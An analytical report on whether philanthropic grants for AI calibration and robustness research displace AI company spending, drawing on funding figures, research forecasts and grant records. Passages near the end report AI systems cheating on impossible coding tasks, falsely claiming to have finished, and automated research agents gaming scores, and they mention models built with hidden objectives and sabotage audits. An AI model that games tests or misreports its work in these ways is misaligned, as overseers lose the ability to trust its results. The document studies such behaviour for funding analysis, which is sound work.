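Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of its research spending goes to safety. A 1% share in 2025 would be $192 million, well below the six funders' total, while a 10% share would be $1.9 billion, more than three times their total. Someone could defend the 1% figure by counting only research on extreme risks, or the 10% figure by counting all efforts to make models honest and dependable.

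The broad definition is more useful for a grant on calibration or robustness, even though much of what it includes has nothing to do with extreme risks. The people at a company most likely to duplicate a calibration project may work on product quality or on training the main model, and have no connection with a safety team. A funder who finds that the safety team is small and concludes that the field is empty could be badly wrong.

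### Headcount, papers and compute pledges

Without published budgets, outsiders most often estimate spending from headcount, as the 2023 estimate did. The main bias of this method is downward, because salaries are a shrinking share of the cost of AI research. Payments to Microsoft alone were 55% of OpenAI's research spending in 2025. If a safety team spends the same share of its budget on computing as the rest of the company, an estimate based on pay and ordinary overheads misses more than half of the team's cost. The team's share may well be lower, since its experiments do not usually require training a very large model from scratch.

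Counting staff by job title can both undercount and overcount reliability work. Many engineers improve reliability without having "safety" in their title, while a safety department can include people who write policy or handle abuse reports. Reorganisations make the counts even less reliable. When OpenAI was reported to have dissolved its preparedness team, which it denied, an outsider counting team members could not have told whether the work had stopped or moved.

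Published papers are easier to verify, but companies choose what to publish. A company may keep a method secret if it gives them an advantage, and is likely to publish a paper that makes it look responsible, so a count of papers overrepresents work with little commercial value. A grantmaker relying on the count could underestimate the reliability research that companies are most eager to do for themselves, because they may publish it least. A count also gives a paper by one intern the same weight as a project that took 30 people and a lot of computing. Many papers have authors from both a company and a university, so a grant may have paid for part of what appears as company output.

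Pledges of computing power at least concern the main cost. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, over four years, to a team working on the control of AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024. A company may not keep such a pledge, and even if it does, a pledge based on computing power at a fixed date becomes a smaller share of the total as the company grows. Suppose a company pledges 20% of its current yearly computing and its computing budget then triples every year, about the rate at which OpenAI's costs have been growing. After three years the budget is 27 times larger, and the pledged amount is 0.7% of it, not 20%.

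The companies' general commitments to buy computing are even less informative about safety. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI, and Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic has signed contracts worth a total of roughly $800 billion. These sums cover computing for both customers and research, and much of Anthropic's total pays for hardware that will arrive over several years.

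### Why the ratio settles so little

What a grant displaces depends on what companies spend on the specific question it funds. Suppose the true figures were known, and companies were spending 100 times as much on reliability as philanthropists. A sceptic might conclude that another grant is too small to matter, and a supporter that the field badly needs independent money, but the overall ratio is not enough to support either conclusion.

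The following three hypothetical situations each involve a $1 million grant. As in the displacement model, *a* is the share of the funded work that a company can use in place of its own.

| | Calibration on short factual questions | Calibration in long conversations | Robustness of a specialised medical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company spending on all reliability work in the field | $500 million | $500 million | $2 million |
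| Philanthropic spending on it | $5 million | $5 million | $20 million |
| Company spending on the grant's question | $20 million | $0 | $2 million |
| Share the company can use, *a* | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Company money displaced | $800,000 | $0 | $1 million |
| Rise in total spending | $200,000 | $1 million | $0 |

The first two grants are in the same field, where companies outspend philanthropists 100 to 1, yet the grant for long conversations adds five times as much as the other. The grant in the medical field adds nothing, even though philanthropists there outspend the only company 10 to 1, because the company's whole budget pays for one team working on exactly the question in the proposal.

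If the companies doubled their $500 million but spent the new money on other questions, the first two results would stay the same. The second result would change if even a small part of the new money paid for a team working on long conversations. A grantmaker therefore learns more from finding out whether any company has people working on the question than from a better estimate of total spending.

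A high ratio does show that a company can afford the research. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion, enough to pay for any university's calibration research many times over. If the company still does not do a piece of research, the reason must be something other than money, such as a shortage of staff or computing, or a low opinion of the research. A sceptic can reply that a company this rich will act as soon as the problem drives customers away. That argument is good only for faults that customers notice, and a grantmaker cannot tell from the ratio whether a proposal addresses one of those.

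Philanthropic and company dollars also buy different things. The 2023 estimate assumed that an employee cost $600,000 a year at OpenAI and $300,000 at Conjecture, so the same sum paid for twice as many people at the smaller employer. But companies can use their own unreleased models, which a university often can't get at any price. A company that spends 100 times as much as a philanthropic funder may have far fewer than 100 times as many people on a problem and still be the only one able to run the decisive experiment.

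### Donors and foundations with a stake in AI companies

The comparison so far treats philanthropists and companies as separate, but they are becoming less separate in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation owned 25.8% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $220 billion when investors valued the company at about $850 billion. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, leads the team that handles the foundation's grants on AI risks. The foundation's expected $250 million makes up about a fifth of the growth in the six funders' giving between 2025 and 2026.

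If a grant from the OpenAI Foundation displaces OpenAI's own spending, the foundation recovers part of the grant through its stake in the company. Suppose the foundation gives a university $3 million for robustness research, and OpenAI responds by cutting its own robustness budget by $3 million. If the company's value rises by the amount it saves, the foundation's stake gains about $770,000 and the other shareholders gain the remaining $2.2 million or so. If the grant came from a foundation with no shares in OpenAI, the whole $3 million gain would go to OpenAI's owners and none would return to the foundation.

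The foundation's connection to OpenAI doesn't show that its grants displace the company's spending. Its grant for SecureBio's detection work, for instance, funded something an AI company was unlikely to build. The connection makes the question of displacement more pressing for grants close to OpenAI's own research, but it might also make the question easier to answer, because the foundation may be able to ask the company what it was planning.

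Anthropic's money reaches charity mostly through individuals. Its seven founders have each promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and each reportedly held just over 1.8% of the company, so the promises cover about a tenth of it. Reports before the November listing put Anthropic's likely value at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. At those prices, the founders' promises would be worth $150 billion to $200 billion, about 100 times what the six funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. This comparison overstates what AI safety is likely to receive, because the promises are not legally binding, the money will go to many causes over many years, and the founders' stakes and the stock price could both fall.

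Other Anthropic employees have promised stock, and the company has said it will match their gifts. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the cost of the match appeared as a non-cash expense in figures Anthropic gave to prospective investors. Because the match is a company expense that becomes philanthropic spending once a charity has it, adding company and philanthropic spending together could count it twice.

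Anthropic employees who give away shares are not drawing on the company's research budget, so in principle their gifts displace company research in the same way as any other donor's. But critics expect these donors to favour technical research over political efforts to restrain the industry. If so, their money will go to the area where companies already spend the most and displacement is most likely. However, unlike other grantmakers, people who have worked at a company know which projects it has turned down. This knowledge could help them avoid displacing company research, if confidentiality rules let them use it.

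New donors can also displace Coefficient Giving, which accounts for about three quarters of the six funders' total in 2025 and 57% of the total expected for 2026. Less is lost in that case, because Coefficient Giving will probably spend the freed money on similar work. It has also encouraged outside donors to fund other opportunities. It estimates that these are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety, largely because Good Ventures is badly placed to fund them.

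Wealth held in company stock can vanish quickly. The FTX Future Fund, funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. It closed in November, when FTX went bankrupt, and charities had to return some of the money. A fall in AI shares could similarly reduce grants from foundations that hold them. A company might have let its own calibration team shrink because such a foundation was paying a university for the same work. The foundation may then have to end the grant just when the company can least afford to rebuild the team.

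## Predicting which reliability research companies will do unaided

Outsiders can rarely see a company's research plans, and the company may not yet have plans for work a year or two away. But outsiders can often infer a company's reasons for doing research and base a forecast on those. The forecast has four steps: name the research question, list the company's motives for answering it, check what the company already does, and judge how its motives will change while the grant runs.

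Suppose a university team asks for $600,000 to find out whether a language model's stated confidence stays accurate when it summarises hospital records. A funder predicting whether companies will answer this question anyway would be describing it too broadly as "calibration", because some company is certain to be working on some part of calibration. A description as narrow as "confidence in summaries of one hospital's records" would also mislead the funder, because no company will ever study exactly that, even if a larger company project would answer the question. The funder can test a description by asking whether a company result that fits it would make the grant pointless.

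A company might do reliability research without a grant to make its product more useful, protect its reputation, comply with regulation, or limit its liability. Hospitals would presumably pay more for summaries they can trust, and a chatbot that invents a drug allergy could end up in the news. Liability gives a company a reason to fix faults, but also a reason not to look for them, since a record of known faults can hurt it in court. If the AI company sells only a general model and a software firm builds the hospital product, the software firm may have most of the motive, and the grant may displace that firm's research.

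A funder can learn what companies are working on now from papers, model documentation, product features, job advertisements and conversations with staff. It then has to predict how the companies' motives will change during the grant. An AI company with no interest in hospital records today could become strongly interested within months if it decided to sell to hospitals directly, and a three-year grant would still have most of its term left.

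Reputation is probably the motive whose effects are hardest to predict. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the advocacy organisation Future of Life Institute, gave Anthropic the highest grade of the AI companies it assessed, partly for its technical research, so visible safety research does earn some public credit. But that grade was only a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and the reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near danger thresholds. Concern for reputation did not prevent this. A company's promise to do research later is therefore much weaker evidence of what it will do than a team already doing that research.

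### A forecast from 2024

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) seems to contain the first systematic forecast of this kind. Delaney, Guest and Williams worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and wanted to help funders outside the companies avoid duplicating company research. The paper covers research at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. This overlaps with reliability research but also includes work such as removing dangerous knowledge from models.

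The researchers looked through the companies' websites for papers from January 2022 to July 2024. They also wrote a program to search a large preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They reviewed the results by hand, kept 80 papers and put each in the single category that fitted best, using a language model as a check. A fault in their code wrongly excluded some papers from the first version, so only the corrected version of 25 September 2024 is safe to cite. Even that version has an inconsistency, with 17 interpretability papers in one sentence and 19 in the table, possibly because the 17 was left over from the first count.

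| Area | Papers | Forecast for company effort |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (training models on people's judgements of their answers) | 31 | No large fall |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | No large fall |
| Robustness | 10 | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies) | 9 | No large fall |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Some growth |
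| Honest AI (getting models to report their beliefs and reasoning accurately) | 3 | Some growth |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's deep learning that might be safer by construction) | 2 | Continued neglect |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Some growth |
| Model organisms of misalignment (models built to show a fault, for study) | 1 | Continued neglect |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | Continued neglect |
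| Control (limiting the harm a model can do even if it works against its developer) | 0 | Some growth |

Delaney and colleagues based their forecasts on how they judged each area would affect a company's reputation, its regulatory position and the usefulness of its products. They described these effects in words and gave no scores. Human feedback did well on all three because it makes chatbots less offensive and much more helpful. Within that area, they expected companies to favour ready-to-use techniques over speculative ones that needed years of work.

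Companies appeared to have little incentive to study model organisms, which are models deliberately made misaligned for research. Publicity about them could alarm people, evidence of deception could lead to regulation, and a company that had documented a fault might be easier to find negligent. Incentives were also weak for multi-agent safety, because it is unclear who is to blame when several companies' systems interact badly. Safety by design was a long-term, uncertain investment with no foreseeable product.

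Robustness and honest AI are the areas closest to a robustness or calibration grant, and the forecast for both supports the sceptic's view that companies will do the work without philanthropic funding. Delaney and colleagues thought robustness would be key to selling AI for high-stakes uses, and that honest AI would be extremely valuable to companies for its usefulness alone. They also warned that companies might keep much of this work to themselves.

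Delaney and colleagues left the values of staff and leaders out of their analysis, because it was unclear how values would affect the choice of research area and because profit might come to matter more. That simplification is reasonable, but it already fitted interpretability research badly. Anthropic had written most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggested that this might reflect the company's own history and values more than any general commercial motive.

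### How the forecast has held up

The forecast was clearly wrong about model organisms, at least for Anthropic. The company's *Alignment Science Blog* lists at least seven pieces of research on them between March 2025 and March 2026. In one, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and used it to practise auditing. In another, they released 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours so that anyone could measure how well auditing methods find them. Seven entries are hard to describe as neglect, though they can't be compared directly with the one paper in the 2024 count because the blog mixes full papers with short notes.

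Delaney and colleagues had allowed for this, noting that Anthropic researchers pioneered the area and might continue against the company's incentives. Another possible explanation is that Delaney and colleagues missed one of the company's motives. In January 2026 Anthropic tested whether its pre-release audits would catch models trained to sabotage the company. A company that relies on such audits needs faulty models to test them, so model organisms are useful to it even though no customer will want one.

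The forecast was partly wrong about multi-agent safety. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that very general AI might first appear as a group of cooperating agents, and proposed keeping such agents in controlled markets with audits and reputation systems. Three months earlier, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by several of the same researchers, had discussed how to design AI agent markets that people can steer safely. In April 2026 Anthropic published experiments in which teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

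This is still a small amount of work. The two Google DeepMind papers are mainly proposals, and Tomašev and colleagues wrote that the idea of general AI emerging from groups of systems had received far less attention than the single-system version. The 2024 count of zero was also partly an artefact of the search, which missed relevant work that Google DeepMind had already published. For example, the title "Melting Pot 2.0" contained none of the search terms.

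Safety by design is the area where the forecast seems to have held. Anthropic's list to July 2026 has nothing on alternatives to deep learning. The nearest entries describe ways to confine dangerous knowledge to removable parts of a model, which is still deep learning and closer to unlearning. This is fairly weak evidence, because the list comes from the blog of one team at one company. Even if companies neglect the area, it has other funders. Delaney and colleagues noted that a UK government agency was putting £59 million into AI with mathematical safety guarantees, so a foundation's grant there could displace public money.

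The entries on removable knowledge also fit the forecast that unlearning research would grow. Research on honest AI seems to have grown too. Anthropic tested lie detection on a set of dishonest models in November 2025 and later trained models to report behaviours they had learned.

Where the forecast was wrong, companies did more than expected, so a funder who relied on it would have overestimated what a grant would add. Two areas are too few to establish a bias, but a bias in this direction is plausible. An analyst who asks whether "AI companies" have a motive is thinking about the typical company, but a single unusual company can fill a gap if it publishes. Suppose each of three companies has a 30% chance of taking up a question, independently of the others. Each one probably won't, but the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. It is therefore better to forecast company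 by company and to consider who inside each company could use the result.

Outside money may also have helped cause the apparent forecasting errors. In *AI Companies’ Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, Delaney and Guest urged governments and philanthropists to fill the gaps. If funders did so and companies then built on the results, the companies' work would be an example of crowding in and would not count against a forecast of what they do unaided. This seems less likely for research on model organisms, which began inside a company.

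A 2024 grant for model organisms may still have been useful, since it might have produced an answer a year sooner. To judge this, a funder would have to compare the grant's specific question with the companies' own projects. The errors do suggest that forecasts that companies will neglect an area become outdated quickly, perhaps within 18 months where companies are changing their products.

### Research after release

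Delaney and colleagues looked only at work on developing safe systems. Counting research on how people use those systems as well reveals a different gap. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) started from 9,439 papers on generative AI, written between January 2020 and March 2025 at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of a language model, they classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

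The companies' research concentrated on stages before release, mainly on training models to behave as intended and on testing them. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risky uses and faults after release. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities' matched. These counts divide each paper among its authors' institutions.

| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
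|---|---|---|
| Medical uses | 9 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive behaviour | 6 | 16 |
| Hallucinations, factual errors and coding errors | 24 | 28 |

Companies devote a larger share of their generative AI papers to accuracy than universities do, as the usefulness motive would predict. Universities published about 2.3 papers on generative AI for every company paper, but the two published nearly equal numbers on accuracy. Strauss and colleagues still include hallucinations among the gaps, and 24 papers from five companies in five years is few. On medical uses, the companies' share of papers is far below their share of generative AI papers overall.

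The method is crude. A paper on calibration that never mentions hallucinations or factual errors would not appear in the accuracy row, and a paper that mentions hospitals only in passing could appear in the medical row. The counts help identify areas to investigate, but they are a poor basis for deciding on a particular proposal.

This evidence suggests that the five AI companies probably aren't doing the research in the hospital proposal, or at least aren't publishing it, but it doesn't cover the software firms that sell to hospitals. Many gaps of this kind are also hard for outside researchers to fill. To study how a model performs in real use, they need logs, error reports and records of how people responded, and the companies hold most of these. Strauss and colleagues consider such access so limited that independent checks of safety claims are nearly impossible. A grant can pay for research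 that nobody else would have funded and still produce little if the grantee can't get the data. A university with a hospital partner may be in a much better position to get it than one that would have to ask an AI company.

### What a count of papers misses

Both studies miss research that companies don't publish. For instance, Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, though companies widely use such systems, which someone must have built and tested.

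The undercount also varies by area, which can change the ranking. Delaney and colleagues considered interpretability fairly harmless to publish, whereas robustness research may help attackers get round a defence. If companies published three quarters of their interpretability projects but only a quarter of their robustness projects, the 19 interpretability papers and 10 robustness papers in the 2024 count would represent about 25 and 40 projects respectively. These publication rates are invented, but a much smaller difference between them would still narrow the gap.

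Secrecy may also be increasing. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that publications fell between 2023 and 2024, especially at Google DeepMind, and linked the fall to competition and the company's move towards products. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the most capable models are now the least transparent, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts about how they trained several of them. A fall in a company's papers on robustness could therefore mean that the company lost interest or that the work became valuable enough to hide, and these explanations have opposite implications for a grant.

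When a company has published little or nothing in an area, its motives help show whether it is neglecting the area or working on it privately. If it has a strong motive to do the research, hidden work is a serious possibility, and a grantmaker should look for other signs before calling the area neglected. Neglect is the more likely explanation when the motive is weak.

### A funder's rule about incompetent failures

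Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, used a forecast to narrow its 2025 call for technical safety proposals. *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to the call's 21 research areas, lists jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment among the funder's favourites. Proposals in that area had to concern inputs that make a model competently pursue an undesirable goal. Inputs that merely make it hallucinate, misunderstand or lose track of a harmless task did not qualify, because the funder expected incompetent failures to "resolve over time as AI developers make their models more generally capable".

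An agent fails competently when it hides a mistake from its supervisor across several steps and adapts as the situation changes. Booking the wrong flight because it misread a date is an incompetent failure. According to the guide, there is no sharp line between the two.

The rule was an eligibility condition only in that one area. In the areas on backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) and on alternatives to adversarial training, Coefficient Giving preferred competent failures but did not require them. In the second of these areas, it gave a different reason, that such failures might be easier to rule out. So the rule does not show that Coefficient Giving considers all work on hallucination or calibration a waste. It had supported the Stanford group that taught Llama to state its confidence.

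The rule covers a case that the displacement rate misses, in which a grant adds almost nothing. A company may have no project on the grantee's question and cut no spending in response to the grant. But if its next model is better at reading dates, the fault disappears as a by-product of work the company was funding anyway. The displacement rate is zero and total spending rises by the full grant, yet the result is almost the same as it would have been without the grant. The rule is also easy to apply, because a grantmaker needs to understand only the fault, not the company's budget.

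Its weakness is that it assumes greater ability removes the fault. On OpenAI's short-question test, the newer model made far fewer errors than the older one because it declined to answer more often, not because it knew more. A developer who trains models to do well on benchmarks that reward guessing could produce a more capable model that is no more willing to admit uncertainty. The ConfidenceBench results also suggest that a more accurate model isn't necessarily better calibrated.

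Commercial pressure could still make the rule's conclusion right in such cases, but the forecast then depends on a company's motives and can fail where customers don't notice the errors.

Users may also move on to harder tasks as models improve. Suppose a model's error rate on a fixed set of tasks falls from 10% to 2%, but users then give it longer tasks on which it again fails 10% of the time. They would encounter about as many failures as before. In February 2026 Anthropic's blog listed a study of whether AI systems will fail by systematically pursuing the wrong goals or by being "a hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. If very capable systems still fail in the second way on hard tasks, work on incompetent failures would stay valuable for longer than the rule assumes.

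Hard tasks also make it difficult to tell a confused mistake from a competent deception. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. A false claim to have finished could be either, and a grantmaker reading a proposal could not tell which until somebody had done the research.

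A more careful version of the rule would depend on the trend for the specific fault. If the fault shrank quickly over the last two or three model generations, on a test of constant difficulty, a funder can reasonably expect it to keep shrinking. If accuracy rose while overconfidence stayed the same, the rule doesn't apply. For the hospital proposal, somebody could check this in a few days by running successive models on the same records, for a tiny fraction of the $600,000.

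### When AI systems do the research

All of these forecasts assume that research costs a company roughly what it costs now. Delaney and colleagues expected AI to assist more and more safety research, and thought companies were especially well placed to benefit because they have their own unreleased models. By 2026 Anthropic was publishing examples. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduces model faults such as flattery and political bias with little human help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which followed in April, described agents that worked on how a weaker model could supervise the training of a stronger one.

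The most relevant study for reliability grants, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), tested whether agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 could reduce ten known faults in small open models. One fault was hallucination, meaning claims that a given source does not support, and another was concealing uncertainty, which is close to a calibration problem.

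Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, received a score and tried again. The score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closed, combined over three to five benchmarks so that failing to improve on any one of them made the total zero. A monitor rejected methods that copied a stronger model's behaviour or used test data, and a separate check disqualified methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

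Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For every fault, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven faults for which 28 experienced safety researchers had proposed methods, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because they could learn from about 150 scored attempts, while the researchers had up to eight hours to submit one idea each and could not revise it.

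The prices are more useful to a funder. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the study's human researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. These figures exclude the chips for training the small models and the considerable work of choosing and checking the benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to a company's real needs. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Training on this data closed 65% of the gap on a test covering all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the test measured only those ten faults, and they did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training.

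If such methods hold up, companies will probably do much more of the research that has a clear score to improve. In the displacement model, a company spent nothing on calibration research because the first dollar would earn $1.50, while capability work earned $2. If agents halve the cost of calibration research, that dollar earns about $3 and the company starts. Agents could close this kind of gap without any change in the company's motives. But agents also make capability work cheaper. If its return also doubled, to $4, the company would still do no calibration research. Chen and colleagues worry about a version of this, in which alignment improves more slowly than capability because its results are harder to measure.

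Anthropic has released the code, so a university can use the same agents. This lowers the cost of a grant project too. A proposal to spend two years searching by hand for a training method that scores better on existing calibration benchmarks therefore needs a very good explanation of why agents could not do it sooner. The hospital proposal is easier to justify, because part of its work is to find out what accurate confidence looks like in a setting that has no established test.

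Agents of this kind need benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues found that improvements on only one benchmark did not generalise. A grant for several independent tests of a neglected fault might therefore get companies' agents working on that fault. Delaney and colleagues argued that companies have an incentive to make safety evaluations too easy to pass, so outside work on these evaluations is worth funding however much the companies do themselves. Grantmakers should usually worry about funding research that a company is already doing, but a company's own safety tests may not be a good substitute for tests written by outsiders.

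Much research also has no reliable score. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, point to tasks that lack clear criteria and that people judge with systematic errors, such as deciding how far good test results show that a system is safe. They expect automated research on these tasks to contain errors that people miss, partly because training on human approval leaves mainly the mistakes that reviewers don't catch, and partly because many copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Even in the August study, where scores were clear and attempts were monitored, Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that reran an unchanged method to get a better score by chance.

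Some calibration research is much easier to check than the rest. Anyone can check a model's confidence on questions with known answers, and companies can now cheaply automate the search for improvements. It is much harder to check whether a model is right to be 80% confident that a research plan will work or that a new system is safe, because the answer may come years later or not at all. Companies are likely to neglect such questions for longer, but grantees will also find them harder to study.

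## Who paid for robustness and calibration research

Research on robustness and calibration has gone on long enough to compare what outsiders funded with what companies did. Philanthropists put millions of dollars into university research on robustness, a field that company researchers had helped to start. Calibration seems to have drawn much less charitable money, and companies produced some of its main results.

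### Early grants for robustness

In 2013 and 2014, researchers at Google and elsewhere showed that altering an image too slightly for people to notice could make a neural network misclassify it. Google researchers also proposed the basic defence, adversarial training, in which developers search for altered images that fool the network and train it to classify them correctly. In 2017 Aleksander Madry's group at MIT published a much stronger version, which searches harder for the most damaging change within a fixed size limit.

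Almost all the philanthropic money for this field came later. Coefficient Giving recommended the grants in the table below under its old name, Open Philanthropy, which still appears on most of the records. Few of those records are dated. *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*, from the grant data site Longterm Wiki, gives December 2019 for one grant. Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* and Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)* both give August 2021, and Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Mellon University — Research on Adversarial Examples* (2026) gives July 2022.

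| University | Lead researcher | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Aleksander Madry | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| UC Berkeley | Jacob Steinhardt | $1,111,000 | Longterm Wiki |
| Washington | Ludwig Schmidt | $730,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Tübingen | Wieland Brendel | $590,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Tübingen | Matthias Bethge | $575,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Carnegie Mellon | – | $343,235 | Longterm Wiki |
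| Stanford | Dimitris Tsipras | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
| Stanford | Shibani Santurkar | $330,792 | Longterm Wiki |
| UC Berkeley | Dawn Song | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| UC Berkeley | David Wagner | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Carnegie Mellon | Zico Kolter | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Southern California | Robin Jia | $320,000 | Good Ventures |
| Tübingen | Matthias Hein | $300,000 | Open Philanthropy |

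Smaller sums went to Cihang Xie at UC Santa Cruz (Open Philanthropy recommended $265,000 in January 2021 and $114,000 later), a group at Stanford ($100,000) and Aditi Raghunathan's postdoctoral research at Berkeley ($87,829, according to Open Philanthropy). In the smallest award, Open Philanthropy reimbursed four researchers $2,351 for the technology costs of a study of robustness to unforeseen attacks. Including a $45,000 language-model grant, described below, these awards total about $7.7 million. Excluding Steinhardt's grant, which also covered other topics, the total is about $6.6 million.

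Most of the grants were small enough that they probably changed how many people in a laboratory worked on robustness, not whether the laboratory worked on it at all. A grant of $330,000 over three years is $110,000 a year. According to Open Philanthropy, Xie's follow-up grant of $114,000 was for the salaries and other costs of two graduate students. Its additional effect depends on whether those students would otherwise have found other funding, worked on something else, or not joined the laboratory.

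The $100,000 gift to Stanford supported Dan Boneh and his doctoral student Florian Tramèr. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) considered Tramèr a very strong student who was already doing excellent work on the security of machine learning. That is a good reason to expect useful results but not additionality, because a strong student with a prominent supervisor would probably have carried on without the gift. But the funder also hoped that more money would move the field in a direction it favoured, and called the gift "a small nudge". If other students chose the subject because it had become easier to fund, the gift's main effect was outside the Stanford group, where it is hardest to observe.

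Several other grants supported early-career researchers, including Jia, Schmidt, Tsipras and Xie. New professors have fewer other sources of money and have not yet settled on what their laboratories will study, so these grants were presumably more likely to change the direction of research. But all of these researchers could have attracted other funders, and some could have worked for companies instead.

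### The programme with the National Science Foundation

Coefficient Giving's largest single payment for reliability work in these years went through the US National Science Foundation (NSF). In February 2023, NSF invited proposals for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a partnership with Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving's name at the time) and Good Ventures. NSF planned to spend $10 million in each of two years, on projects of up to $1.5 million. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned total.

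What that $5 million added depends on what NSF would have done alone, assuming the $20 million included it:

| What NSF would have done alone | Effect of the $5 million |
|---|---|
| Run the same $20 million programme | Nothing added to this field; $5 million more for other science |
| Run a $15 million programme | $5 million added to this field |
| Run no such programme | $20 million added to this field; $15 million less for other science |

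In the last case, each philanthropic dollar brought in $3 of NSF money. Neither the call for proposals nor the award announcement shows which case is closest to the truth. The close match between the joint programme's terms and the philanthropist's interests is some evidence against the first case.

NSF did try to exclude research that would have happened anyway, by refusing to fund proposals that improved safety mainly as a side effect of better performance on standard tasks. Coefficient Giving's later call had a similar rule on incompetent failures, but NSF's rule applied to every proposal. NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so the programme supported robustness to rare events and changed conditions, not the adversarial robustness that the earlier grants had funded. Calibration research was eligible because the call listed unjustified confidence in unfamiliar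 conditions as one of the silent failures NSF wanted to prevent.

NSF announced $10.9 million for the programme's first 11 projects. The GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, places them in the programme's first year. Only two of the project summaries clearly concern systems that generate text or other content. Most of the rest deal with robots, vehicles, power systems or methods for them. Companies that build chatbots are unlikely to do much research on the stability of power grids, so the grants had little of their spending to displace. But a project at the University of Virginia to stress-test software for autonomous vehicles may be close to what vehicle companies do themselves.

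### Robustness money since 2025

In 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered about $40 million over five months, through its *Request for Proposals*, for technical AI safety research in 21 areas. Five of these areas were in adversarial machine learning, including four of the eight it was most eager to fund. Open Philanthropy set no separate budget for the five. An equal split among all 21 areas would have given them about $9.5 million, more than all the early awards combined, but the actual amount could differ greatly.

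The subject had also changed, because robustness in this call mostly meant that a language model keeps to its safety rules when a team of testers tries hard to make it break them. Coefficient Giving judged that adversarial training had failed to produce agents that reliably avoid misaligned goals, and it asked for alternatives. One was latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity instead of its input during training, so that the model learns to behave well even when no one has found the exact text that would cause a failure. Open Philanthropy had already recommended the $45,000 grant for a project on this method led by Stephen Casper. A small grant may have helped the funder see where a larger call should go, which would be a real benefit, but it doesn't show whether companies adopted the method.

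The nonprofit FAR.AI, which studies robustness among other topics, announced funding commitments made in 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The commitments also cover policy research, fellowships and events. Its main supporters include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies. FAR.AI also makes grants, using $12 million from Coefficient Giving.

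With this many funders, each may have displaced another, and the company money is especially hard to interpret. Outside research may have persuaded companies to pay for more of it, or they may see it as a cheap substitute for doing their own.

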